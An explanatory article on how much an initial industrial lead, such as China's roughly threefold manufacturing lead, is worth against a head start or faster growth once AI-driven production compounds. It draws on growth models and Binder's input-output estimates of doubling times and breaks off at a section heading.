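# Initial industrial stock versus growth rate when automated production compounds

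## What does it mean for automated production to compound?

Automated production compounds when machines directed by artificial intelligence build more machines without human workers, so each addition to industry increases the capacity to build more. No economy works this way yet. A country's industrial stock is its factories, machines, power plants and other physical capital at a given moment, and the large manufacturing countries took decades to build theirs. China now manufactures roughly three times as much as the United States. If automated production compounded, that lead might determine which country is ahead, or it might vanish within a few years, depending on how fast industry could grow and who started first.

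The growth rate, written g, is the continuous yearly rate at which the stock expands. The doubling time, T, is how long the stock takes to become twice as large. Each follows from the other:

T = 0.693 / g

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Growth of 3% a year means a doubling time of about 23 years, which is close to the present pace: world manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024, according to the United Nations' *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics 2025* (2025). An industry that grows by 100% in a year has a doubling time of one year. Its continuous rate, though, is 69.3%, because what it builds in January is already helping to build more in February. At 3% the two ways of counting almost agree, and at high speeds they drift far apart.

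### Why industry grows slowly today

If a town has a thousand lathes and a thousand people who can run them, a second thousand lathes would add almost nothing to its output, because nobody would be free to work them. The same limit applies less strictly to national economies. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, describes capital and labour as "gross complements", which means that more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other, and the scarcer of the two limits output. Machines accumulate as output grows but workers do not, so sustained growth has required technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, such technology has raised productivity by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

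This limit also explains why countries invest so little of what they make. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, points out that new factories are of little use without people to staff them. As a result, according to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital.

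Two centuries of automation have not removed the limit that human labor places on growth. Trammell and Korinek explain why by dividing production into tasks. When machines take over some tasks, people move into the ones that are left. If the number of tasks that still need people halves, each of those tasks gets twice as many workers. Output rises just as it would if workers had become more productive, but people remain the bottleneck, and growth continues only as long as machines keep taking over more tasks. This changes at full automation, when AI and robots can do all the mental and manual work that production needs. A country can then manufacture the labor it was short of, along with everything else.

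### The equation for reinvested capital

Trammell and Korinek write down a simple rule for this state. It applies to the making of capital goods, which are goods used to produce other goods, such as machine tools, steel structures and generators. Let K be the industrial stock and A the output that one unit of capital makes in a year. Let s be the share of output that the country reinvests, and δ (delta) the share of the stock that wears out each year. In a year the country adds sAK to its stock and loses δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

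g = sA − δ

The growth rate equals the share of output reinvested times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Growth compounds because this rate doesn't depend on the size of the stock. A stock twice as large adds twice as much each year and so grows at the same rate. In today's economy, A would fall if a country built machines much faster than it gained workers. Each machine would produce less, which would end the investment boom. Under full automation, robots and computer chips supply the labor for each new factory, so A can hold steady while K multiplies.

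American manufacturing in 2022 provides a worked example. It produced $2.6 trillion of value from $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to official statistics cited in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that misprints the trillions as billions. That makes A about 0.48. The example also assumes, for illustration, that 8% of the stock wears out each year.

| Share of output reinvested (s) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time (T) |
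|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% a year | 43 years |
| 50% | 16% a year | 4.3 years |
| 100% | 40% a year | 1.7 years |

The first row looks much like the present. Every 100 units of capital produce 48 units of output. People consume about 38 of these, and the other 10 or so go back into industry, where 8 replace what has worn out. Reinvesting five times as much makes the stock grow 25 times as fast, because replacing worn-out capital takes the same 8 units in every row. The stock would shrink if less than one-sixth of output were reinvested.

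These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The value of A comes from factories staffed by people and covers only manufacturing, but an industry that reproduces itself also needs mines, power plants and construction. Among estimates that include the rest of the economy, Binder's is a doubling about once a year.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth in physical production once automated factories build more automated factories. Its researchers picture a large set of factories in which some machines make parts for others, and only the whole set can reproduce itself. The phrase "self-replicating robots", which often appears in the same discussions, can mislead because the researchers do not expect any single robot to copy itself.

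### What economic theory predicts

Trammell and Korinek's main finding is that automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even without automating research. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so total output is the sum of what machines make and what people make. Human output grows slowly if at all, while machine output compounds and soon makes up nearly all of the total. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. This requires no new inventions once the machines exist. It fails only if people reinvest almost nothing, or if A is so low that machines take very long to produce as much as went into building them. If inventors also keep raising A, the doubling time shrinks as the economy expands.

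Automating research while people still do the production does less for growth than automating production. New ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances. Using a well-known estimate of how quickly that happens across the American economy, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth with a constant population. It could bring a burst of rapid progress, which might well produce the robots that automate production. They also stress that the estimate varies widely between industries, and that the estimates for computer hardware and software support the opposite conclusion.

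For the industrial stock to compound, only the production of capital goods has to be automated. A country's stock of machinery could keep doubling even if it still employed human nurses, singers and barbers and the number of people limited its output of those services. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of land and minerals that accounts for 5% of output, accumulating machines alone can no longer sustain exponential growth indefinitely, but the long-run growth rate is still more than ten times as high as without automation.

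All of this depends on full automation, which no country has reached. When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025, they found that capital and labour were still complements and that growth was not speeding up. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also showed little sign of a takeoff. In August 2026, Binder reported that AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Binder still judged that current systems were not close to being able to do the full range of human work. Physical automation is further behind. Few autonomous robots exist, and the machine tools needed to build more are in short supply.

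The lack of signs in economic data is weaker evidence than it seems. Trammell and Korinek note that ordinary statistics would give very little warning if AI automated research first and production followed quickly. They also argue that full automation does not depend on a sudden breakthrough in cheap robots. As long as somebody can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. We can't infer from this argument when that will happen.

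### The threefold lead

The question is pressing because American companies lead in several areas of AI, while China has the largest manufacturing sector in the world. *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, puts China at nearly 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output and the United States at around 12%. The figures trace back to the trade economist Richard Baldwin, whose *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* used an OECD database that ran to 2020. It found that China's share was three times the American share and larger than those of the next nine countries combined.

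The ratio has barely changed since. *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (Baldwin, 2025), which uses data to 2022, found that China's share of world output had fallen by almost one percentage point and the United States' share had risen by nearly half a point.

China's lead over the United States is much smaller when measured by value added instead of gross output. Gross output is the total sales of all manufacturers, so it counts some goods more than once. If one firm sells a circuit board for $60 and another builds it into a phone that sells for $100, gross output is $160. Value added, which subtracts the materials and parts that each firm buys, is at most $100. China specialises in electronics and other industries that buy many parts, which inflates its gross output. By value added, Baldwin put China at almost twice the United States in 2020. For 2023,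 CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might* gives China 28% of the world total, or $4.66 trillion. United Nations data quoted in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* give it 29%, almost 12 percentage points ahead of the United States, a ratio of about 1.7.

Neither measure directly gives the industrial stock, which is what compounds. The relevant number is the stock ratio R, the larger country's industrial stock divided by the smaller country's. Yearly output can stand in for stock only if a unit of capital produces about as much in both countries. Dollar figures also distort the comparison, in the opposite direction from the double counting. According to *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. When prices differ that much,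 equal dollar sales can represent very different numbers of machines. R = 3 is best treated as a convenient round figure for a lead that could be smaller.

### Two intuitions about who wins

When automated production compounds, each country's growth builds on the industrial stock it already has, so the country with the larger initial stock keeps its lead if growth rates are equal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one and would stay eight times as large if both grew at the same exponential rate. Similarly, if one country starts with 3 units of industrial stock and a rival with 1, they will have 24 and 8 after three doublings each. The ratio is still three to one, but the gap has widened from 2 units to 16. SemiAnalysis expects the larger manufacturer's relative lead to grow as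 well, because robots that build robots get cheaper and better with every unit produced. The country that already produces the most would gain the most from this, which would make it very hard for others to compete.

The opposite intuition is that a threefold lead matters little when industry can double quickly. Such a lead is worth less than two doublings, or less than one if measured by value added. Growing threefold takes decades at today's rates but under two years in an economy that doubles every year. Binder remarks that a two-year head start in such an economy means four times the production. An earlier essay, Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, claimed that even at growth rates in the tens of percent a year, the leading countries would far outproduce those behind within a decade at most. On this view, starting early or growing fast matters most, and inherited factories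 add only a modest advantage.

Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The case for the larger base assumes that the two countries begin automated growth together and then grow at the same rate. The case for the early starter assumes a start gap, d, between the times when the two countries begin automated compounding growth, and assumes that the country behind keeps growing at close to its old pace until it starts. How long such a gap could last depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from the country that has it first to others. Economists who study past technologies tend to expect rivals to imitate and catch up. Others expect an early lead in AI to reinforce itself, because better systems bring wider use and wider use pays for more machines. Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND has built a model in which either outcome can occur. Sytsma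 (2026) writes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that earlier debate often rested on "competing intuitions", with no shared framework for telling a temporary lead from a lasting one.

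## How much time is a threefold lead in industry worth?

An industrial lead is a ratio between two stocks, while a head start is a length of time. We can compare them by converting both into doublings. Suppose each country's industry grows at a constant rate once automated growth begins there. Call the country with the larger industrial stock A and the other B (A no longer stands for output per unit of capital). In units of B's starting stock, B begins with 1 and A with R.

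### Counting a lead in doublings

To reach the stock that A had at the start, B must double n times, where 2ⁿ = R. Taking logarithms gives

n = log₂(R) = ln(R) / 0.693

A twofold lead is worth one doubling. A threefold lead is worth 1.58 doublings, which is between one and two because B's stock grows from 1 to 2 in the first doubling and would pass 3 on its way to 4 in the second. A ninefold lead is worth 3.17 doublings, only twice as much as a threefold lead, because B has to triple its stock twice.

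Very large leads are therefore worth less time than their size suggests. According to The Spectator, China built 31 million cars and trucks in 2024 and the United States built 10.5 million, a ratio of about three. Chinese shipyards account for more than 55% of the world's completed ships and American yards for less than 0.1%, a ratio of at least 550. If output can stand in for industrial stock, China's lead is worth 1.6 doublings in vehicles and about nine in ships.

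For manufacturing as a whole, the number of doublings depends on the measure. Tata (2025), in *US can't overcome manufacturing gap with China*, uses World Bank data for 2024 that put China 60% ahead at market prices, a lead worth 0.68 doublings. The Spectator adjusts for lower prices in China and finds a threefold lead, worth 1.58 doublings. It also cites a comparison of 23 physical products that puts China more than four times ahead, or more than two doublings. The highest and lowest estimates therefore differ by more than 1.3 doublings, almost as much as a threefold lead is worth.

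Initial investment also has a logarithmic effect on timing. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a post that models the shift to automated growth in the United States, includes a simple example in which investors divert part of national output into a robot sector that reproduces itself. The whole economy doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of output each year, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by roughly seven years, because 130 is about seven doublings and the robot sector doubles about once a year.

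### Why the lead does not run out

To turn doublings into time, multiply by the doubling time:

time value of the lead = T × log₂(R)

If industry doubles every year, a threefold lead is worth 19 months. It is tempting to conclude that B will have caught up 19 months after automated growth begins. That is a mistake if both countries begin together and grow at the same rate. After 19 months B has reached 3 units, which is where A began, but A has meanwhile reached 9. The growth terms cancel:

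A's stock / B's stock = (R × e^(gt)) / e^(gt) = R

The absolute gap, (R − 1) × e^(gt), where t is the time since growth began, doubles whenever the stocks do. But B stays 19 months behind A on the same growth path, even after a decade.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a closely related error in an earlier post by the same writer about competing AI projects, which confused leads measured in accumulated ideas with leads measured in clock time. "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world. The review compares two projects that share nothing with each other to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. If one car enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

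A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone's growth speeds up. At 3% a year, a threefold lead is worth 37 years. If both countries switched to yearly doubling on the same day, it would be worth 19 months, but A would still have three times as much industry as B. For AI projects, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that keeping a three-year lead while general progress accelerates is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century. This conclusion applies if the leader produces only a small part of the progress that everyone uses.

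What fast growth reduces, then, is the head start that B would need to cancel A's lead.

### When the smaller country starts first

Suppose B begins automated growth and A stands still for a period d, the start gap. By the time A begins, B has doubled d/T times and the ratio has fallen to

R / 2^(d/T)

If both countries grow at the same rate from then on, the ratio stays at that value. B overtakes A before A begins if the start gap is longer than T × log₂(R), and it then keeps its lead. The table gives the head start B needs.

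| Stock ratio (R) | Doublings | T = 1 month | T = 6 months | T = 1 year | 3% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.7 months | 4.1 months | 8.1 months | 16 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 23 years |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.6 months | 9.5 months | 19 months | 37 years |
| 4 | 2 | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months | 46 years |
| 9 | 3.17 | 3.2 months | 19 months | 38 months | 73 years |

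In reality, A would keep growing while it waited. If it grew at its old rate g₀, B would need a head start of ln(R) / (g − g₀). With yearly doubling, a threefold lead and an old rate of 3%, that is almost 20 months instead of 19. The correction is negligible whenever automated growth is much faster than ordinary growth.

The lead grows if the side with more industry also starts first. If industry doubles yearly and A starts a year before B, A's threefold lead becomes sixfold by the time B starts and stays sixfold after that.

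A country that never joins in falls behind without limit. 80,000 Hours warns in its introduction to *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview with a researcher who developed much of the argument for explosive growth, that a country which delays could face rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times its size. A rival that begins with one-third of the delaying country's industry needs 4.9 doublings to become ten times as large, 8.2 to become 100 times as large and 11.6 to become 1,000 times as large. If the rival's industry doubles every year, the tenfold advantage takes nearly five years. If it doubles every three months, the rival is ten times as large after 15 months and 1,000 times as large after less than three years.

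The formula also shows how hard it is to overcome a very large initial lead. Forethought considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the whole world. In its example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. Closing a 400-fold gap takes 8.6 doublings, so the company's capital would have to double about once a month. If it doubled yearly, catching up would take more than eight and a half years. Forethought thinks monthly doubling is unlikely right after AI matches human abilities, but more plausible for the stronger systems that might follow.

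### How slowly industry must double for the larger base to stay ahead

The condition can also be turned round. If we know the start gap but not the doubling time, A stays ahead as long as

T > d / log₂(R)

The value on the right is the break-even doubling time. An earlier start outweighs a larger base only if industry doubles in less time than this.

| Start gap (d) | R = 1.6 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
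| 6 months | 8.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 17.7 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 35.4 months | 15.1 months | 12 months |

If industry doubles every year, a country with three times its rival's industry can start automated production a year later than the rival and still be 1.5 times as large when it starts. A country with only 60% more industry would already have fallen behind by then, because its lead is worth eight months of growth.

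In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans do) and still win the race to industrial dominance. If both countries' industries grow equally fast, it could do so only if its initial industrial lead is worth more doublings than the other country gains by starting first.

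Estimates of the doubling time fall on both sides of these break-even values. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to around two if people saved moderately. A threefold lead would then survive any start gap shorter than 38 months. Forethought argues that very small machines could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. If all of industry doubled weekly, a threefold lead would be worth 11 days.

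### Testing the two-year head start

Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production follows from the start-gap formula with a doubling time of one year (2^(2/1) = 4). It assumes a rival that has the same initial industry and has not yet begun to grow. After two years, the early starter would be only a third larger than a rival that began with three times as much industry, and the same size as one that began with four times as much.

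The result also depends on reinvesting nearly all output. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half of its output would double every 20 months. A two-year head start would then multiply the early starter's industry by 2.3, which is still less than that of a rival with three times its initial industry. It would need a head start of almost 32 months to match the rival.

A bigger difficulty with the first two years is that today's economy cannot begin doubling every year straight away, because it produces a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively few of the machines that build other machines. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* reaches similar figures by calculating the fastest that the present American economy could grow while keeping consumption at its current level.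 It uses energy production as the best single indicator of the economy's size. If equipment runs for the same hours as today, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, 6.2 to reach four times its original level and 7.7 to reach eight times. If everything runs round the clock, these times fall to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years, before allowing for construction delays.

Even in the faster case, an early starter would not have doubled its energy production after two years. A rival that started then with three times as much industry would still be more than 1.5 times as large. But the rival would have to go through the same slow first stage while the early starter moved into faster growth. A two-year head start is therefore worth less than one doubling at first, but once both countries have reached their maximum growth rate g, it has multiplied the early starter's relative size by e^(2g).

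The rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* give these results:

| Scenario | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time (T) | Eventual value of a two-year start | Early starter's final size relative to a rival that began three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours | 0.53 a year | 15.7 months | 2.9-fold | 0.96 |
| Present operating hours, robots and computers cost nothing | 0.57 a year | 14.6 months | 3.1-fold | 1.04 |
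| Equipment runs round the clock | 0.71 a year | 11.7 months | 4.1-fold | 1.38 |

In the last row, the fourfold figure is about right for where the two countries end up, but not for where they stand after two years. The early starter reaches eight times its original energy production after 4.9 years. By then the rival, 2.9 years into its own transition, would have grown about 2.6-fold, to 7.7 times the early starter's original production, so the early starter draws level at about this point.

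In the first row, the side with the two-year head start never catches up. A two-year head start offsets a threefold lead in industry at a growth rate of 0.55 a year, and small changes in the assumptions can move the result above or below that rate. These growth rates are probably too low for an economy designed around machines. As *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out, a mining company without human workers needs no offices, payroll systems or vehicles with driver's cabs. If growth sped up enough for industry to double every six months, a two-year head start would eventually be worth a factor of 16, far more than a threefold lead.

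### When growth rates differ

Now suppose that A and B begin on the same day but grow at different rates, gA and gB. After time t, A has R × e^(gA × t) and B has e^(gB × t). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the date at which B draws level:

t = ln(R) / (gB − gA)

B can catch up with A only if it grows faster. Any advantage in growth rate is enough, provided that growth continues for long enough. For example, if A doubles every 12 months and B every eight, their continuous growth rates are 0.69 and 1.04 a year, and B makes up a threefold lead in 3.2 years.

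By that time both economies will be much larger. Let ρ (rho) be the ratio of the growth rates, gB / gA. The number of times A doubles before B draws level is

log₂(R) / (ρ − 1)

and A's stock expands by a factor of R^(1/(ρ − 1)). For a threefold lead:

| B's growth rate relative to A's (ρ) | A's doublings before B draws level | A's expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15.8 | 59,000-fold |
| 1.25 | 6.3 | 81-fold |
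| 1.5 | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3-fold |

If B grows 50% faster than A, it can overcome A's threefold lead early in the industrial explosion, but if it grows only 10% faster, it probably can't catch up on Earth at all. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates that the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries roughly 10,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. If energy use rose in step with industry, A would need far more energy than that before B caught up.

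Doubling both countries' growth rates halves the time B takes to catch up with A, but each country still goes through the same number of doublings first. If the number of possible doublings is limited, whether B catches up depends on the ratio of its growth rate to A's.

### Combining a head start with faster growth

B may have both advantages. Let T_A and T_B be the two doubling times, and let t be the time since B began. Once A has also begun, we can write its remaining lead in doublings as

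log₂(R) − d / T_B − (t − d) × (1 / T_B − 1 / T_A)

The first term is A's original lead and the second is the number of doublings B completes before A begins. The last term is what B gains afterwards by growing faster. B draws level when the whole expression reaches zero, which happens at

t = (ln(R) − gA × d) / (gB − gA)

This holds if B grows faster than A and did not pass A during the start gap. If B passed A during the gap but A then grows faster, the same equation gives the date when A regains the lead.

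In this example, A begins with three times as much industry as B, but B starts one year earlier and doubles every 12 months, while A doubles every 15 months. The last two columns show what would happen if A also doubled every 12 months.

| Years since B began | B's stock | A's stock (doubles every 15 months) | Ratio A/B | A's stock (doubles every 12 months) | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
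| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.31 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.1 | 1.14 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 0.99 | 24 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 27.6 | 0.86 | 48 | 1.50 |

A's threefold lead equals 1.58 doublings, and B's one-year head start removes one of them. After that, B doubles once a year while A completes 0.8 doublings, so B gains 0.2 doublings a year. B closes the remaining gap of 0.58 doublings in 2.9 years and draws level shortly before the end of the fourth year. B would need almost eight years to catch up through faster growth alone, and would never catch up with only the head start.

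### Three meanings of "decisive"

Whether a lead is decisive depends on whether the goal is to be ahead at a given date, to reach a given output first, or to be ahead when growth ends.

Being ahead at a given date matters most if the two countries might fight or negotiate then. In the worked case, A would have the advantage in a conflict after three years and B would have it after five. Being slightly larger may not be enough, however. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, which might be enough for military dominance. To become twice as large as A, B needs a head start worth one more doubling, which raises the necessary gap from 19 months to 31 if both economies double every year. Size can't be the whole explanation, since China already makes about three times as much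 as the United States by gross output and does not dominate it militarily. The suggestion is more convincing if the larger economy has also developed much better technology as it grew.

A country might instead need to be the first to reach a certain output, for example enough to produce a large arsenal or to build a defence against one. If that output is Q, in the same units as before, B reaches it after T_B × log₂(Q) and A after d + T_A × log₂(Q / R). In the worked case, A reaches 10 units first, after 3.2 years against B's 3.3, but B reaches 20 first, after 4.3 years against A's 4.4. The higher the threshold, the more it favours the country that grows faster over the one with the larger base. A meets any threshold below 3 before automated growth begins. If the growth rates are equal, the same country is first to every threshold above A's starting stock.

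Which country ends up ahead depends on how growth stops. If both stop on the same date, perhaps because of an agreement, the ratio between their industries on that date becomes permanent. If each instead grows until it reaches its own limits of land, energy or technology, an early lead is temporary. The country behind keeps growing after the leader has stopped, and their final sizes depend on those limits, not on how much industry each started with.

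Forethought describes an exception, in which a country could use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody yet controls. These are above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of the world's output would normally lose much of that share once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. If it had already claimed those resources, the others would have the same technology but far fewer resources to use it on.

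## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

The head start a smaller country needs is proportional to the doubling time of automated industry. Nobody can measure that doubling time yet, so researchers calculate how quickly today's factories, mines and power plants could duplicate themselves if labour were no obstacle. In the most detailed calculation, Binder finds that an economy using present American production methods could double every 9 to 14 months if people consumed nothing. Methods chosen to suit machines would shorten this to 4 to 8 months.

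### From input-output tables to a growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Its entries for aluminium, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

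To calculate growth, we also need a capital table, which lists the machines, buildings and vehicles that each industry must own to produce one dollar of output a year. A carmaker, for example, uses up steel with every car but keeps its presses for years.

Leontief's dynamic model joins the two tables in a material balance, which Tarasova and Tarasov (2018), in *Dynamic Intersectoral Models with Power-Law Memory*, write as a matrix equation. Whatever an industry produces has four possible uses: other industries use it up as material, it replaces worn-out capital, it adds new capital, or people consume it. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance is

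x = Mx + Wx + gCx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. For each unit of output, M gives the materials used up, W the capital that wears out in a year and C the capital the industry must own. The last term is the new capital needed for growth, since an industry growing at rate g must expand its capital at the same rate.

If g is too high, the industries cannot make all the capital they need, and if it is too low, they produce a surplus. As long as every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, there is exactly one rate at which everything balances and every industry has a positive output. This rate is an eigenvalue and the matching list of outputs is its eigenvector, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the pair exists. The rate g is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of C(I − M − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of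 that product give the total capital needed for an extra unit of net output, including the capital of suppliers and of their suppliers.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann posed a more general form of the problem in 1937. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a textbook treatment, models an economy as a set of activities that turn some goods into others one period later. The task is to find the mix of activities for which the output of every good is at least α times the input, with α as large as possible. If α is 2, the economy doubles each period.

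Von Neumann also proved that in equilibrium the interest factor equals the growth factor, α, so investors earn the rate at which the economy expands. An economy that doubled every year would have an interest rate of 100%, compared with about 5% today. Tying up money in a slow construction project or a very durable machine would become extremely expensive.

A real economy does not start with the mix of industries that grows fastest. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes turnpike theorems, which say that the best long-run path is nearly the same as the path of fastest growth. A country with the wrong mix does best to first build up the industries that reproduce capital, much as a driver may take a detour to reach a motorway. This adjustment makes the first doubling slower than later ones.

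### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, including robots. Each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 40 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a machine shop builds one new machine a year. One machine in ten wears out each year.

Let y be the yearly output of steel in tonnes and m the yearly output of machines. The two balances are

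steel: y = 10m

machines: m = (g + 0.1) × (y/40 + m)

The second bracket in the machine equation is the number of machines at work, with y/40 in steelworks and m in machine shops. New machines must enlarge that number at rate g and also replace the tenth that wears out. Substituting 10m for y gives

m = (g + 0.1) × 1.25m

The m cancels, which leaves g = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year, a doubling time of almost exactly one year. The matrix method gives the same growth rate, because the largest eigenvalue is 1.43 and its reciprocal is 0.7.

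We can check this with 100 machines. Twenty of them work in steelworks and make 800 tonnes of steel a year, and the other 80 use that steel to build 80 machines. Ten machines wear out, so the stock grows at a rate of 70 a year. If 50 machines worked in steelworks instead, the other 50 could build only 50 machines a year, and three-quarters of the steel would go unused. After wear, the stock would grow at a rate of 40 a year.

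In this example, doubling the productivity of steelworks would raise g only from 0.7 to 0.79, while doubling the productivity of machine shops would raise it to 1.23, because they hold most of the capital.

### The calculation for the United States

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder solves the same equations for 398 American industries. The purchase data come from the government's tables for 2017. The capital consists of about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, plus roughly $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants that industry relies on.

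Binder first assumes that robots cost nothing, so labour is free. At the hours that plants actually ran, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, so the economy doubles in 1.1 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the rate would be 1.38 and the economy would double in six months. Longer hours reduce the capital needed per unit of output but not the materials, since each tonne of steel still takes the same amount of ore.

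The highest rate is a theoretical limit because it assumes that production never stops. A more realistic case assumes round-the-clock operation as in a wartime emergency, with normal pauses for maintenance and cooling. This case comes from a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. Both rates assume that machines wear out with age, regardless of use. If they wore out in proportion to use, the wartime rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the theoretical limit about 9 points lower.

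The next step replaces free labour with robots and computers. Binder assumes a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000, excluding the computing that controls it. Working nearly all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks. Replacing any worker, manual or mental, also requires computing. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a thousand trillion operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, one server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers.

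Each industry in the model buys robots and computing in proportion to the wages it now pays. These purchases lower the wartime growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because robots make up only 1.4% of the fast-growing economy's output and data centres 0.5%. Machinery makes up 17% of that output, compared with 1% of American output today.

By the figures in Part 1, a tenfold increase in computing costs cuts the wartime growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. Binder understated this effect in a later summary, writing in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so computing could cost much more than in the tenfold case, or much less.

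Binder then accounts for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, and finally for construction delays. Each row of the table includes the changes above it.

| Growth rate per year | Present plant use | Full use of existing shifts | Wartime operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
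| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Final doubling time | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

The first three rows treat a factory as productive the moment its materials leave the supplier. Binder explains the effect of a delay with a model that has only one kind of capital. Each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit goes into service after a lag of L years. The capital that enters service today is therefore the output of the smaller stock that existed L years ago. If the economy grows steadily at rate g, that earlier stock was exp(−g × L) times the present one, so

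g = a × exp(−g × L)

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the exponential factor is close to one and the delay hardly matters. When the lag is long, the economy outgrows each project before it is finished, and more productive machines help much less. Solving the equation for several values of a gives these doubling times, in months:

| Output per unit of capital (a) | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
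|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| 1.4 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 11.9 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Machines that are ten times as productive make the economy double ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only 3.4 times as fast if there is a one-year delay.

In the full model, buildings and other structures make up about half of all capital. Binder gives them an average lag of six months and equipment a lag of one month. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, their average lag is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months, which would make the main estimate slightly pessimistic. Even with an average lag of two years for structures and none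 for equipment, the wartime rate would be 0.49 instead of 0.79, a doubling time of 17 months.

A threefold industrial lead equals 14 to 22 months of growth at Binder's final doubling times. If both countries could grow at the maximum rate from the day they began, the one with more industry could therefore start a year later and stay ahead, but probably not two years later.

### In what sense the rate is a maximum

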